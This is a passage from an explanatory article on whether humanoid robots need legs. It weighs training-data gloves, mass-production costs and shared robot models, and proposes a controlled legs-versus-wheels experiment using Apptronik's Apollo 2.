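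The robot's hands don't have to be human-shaped either. To collect training data, a company can give people a device that resembles the robot's hand instead of building a robot hand that resembles a person's. Ai and colleagues cite earlier research in which recordings from hand-held devices suited several kinds of robot. Sunday uses a glove that matches the hand of its robot, Memo. People can collect data with it almost as easily as with an ordinary glove, and less of the data has to be converted for the robot to learn from it. The drawback is that people have to make these recordings specially, whereas enormous numbers of videos of bare hands already exist.

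Mass production is a better argument for legs, because it could make even a robot that can do more than its job requires cheap. This could happen if most buyers chose the same humanoid while the makers of wheeled robots divided the rest of the market among dozens of designs. Agility hopes that making ten times as many robots will cut the cost of parts by 60%. If every maker's costs fell at that rate, a humanoid that cost two thirds more than a wheeled robot at equal volume would cost the same once its maker built only 3.6 times as many. Unitree already sells a small two-legged humanoid for under $4,000, so legs need not be expensive, although a robot strong enough for factory work needs much better legs.

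A maker can use the same arms, hands, cameras and computer on legs or wheels, as Apptronik does with Apollo 2, which weakens the assumption that wheels mean many designs. Sales of the walking Apollo then make the wheeled one cheaper too, and only the lower half has to recover its own costs. Shared models also give customers less reason to avoid an unusual body, since they can keep the software. If anything, these models make the market safer for small manufacturers, who no longer have to develop their own.

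Sales volume can also come from customers who don't need the robot to do work. Shows and laboratories buy most humanoids at present, and they often want legs for their own sake. If they keep buying in large numbers, walking robots may one day be cheap enough that a factory chooses one even for a flat floor, where legs aren't needed. The comparison of costs doesn't rule this out.

### An experiment that would settle it

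Apollo 2 is convenient for directly comparing legs with wheels, since it comes with either. A researcher could use the same arms, hands, cameras and model on both versions, and give each the same number of hours of practice on its own base. With unequal practice, the result might only show which version had more data. The two robots would then do the same list of jobs in the same buildings, in random order. The list would have to come from the work people do there, because a robot maker could favor its own design by including too many stairs or leaving them out.

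The researcher would record the time each job took, every intervention, the damage from failures and the jobs the wheeled robot couldn't reach. If a person did those jobs instead, their wages would count toward the cost of the wheeled arrangement. Each total would also include fences, charging and floor space, because a robot that can fall may need more room. Dividing each total by the number of finished jobs would give the cost per completed task.

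Such a test would be fairly cheap. It would need about 900 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling an 80% success rate from 85%. At five minutes per attempt, testing both versions would take 150 hours. At $37.60 an hour for the hypothetical robot with a full-time helper, that would cost about $5,600, plus the expense of preparing the robots and the model. Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz would be a good job to include, since Apollo can already do it.

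Each study so far supplies part of this evidence. Gemini Robotics 2 ran on robots with and without legs, but they did different jobs. π0.7 did the same job on a new robot, but that robot had no legs, and Physical Intelligence compared it with human operators instead of another robot body. The π0.5 experiment isolated how much data from different robots helped, but tested the result on only one kind of robot. The computer comparison of 25 two-armed robots included a humanoid and a wheeled robot with a lift, and found little difference in how much of the surrounding space each could reach, but no robot had to complete a task.

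If the two Apollos worked equally well on flat ground, the choice at each site would depend on the price difference and on how much of the work lies beyond a step or a narrow gap. A site manager could measure the second in an afternoon.
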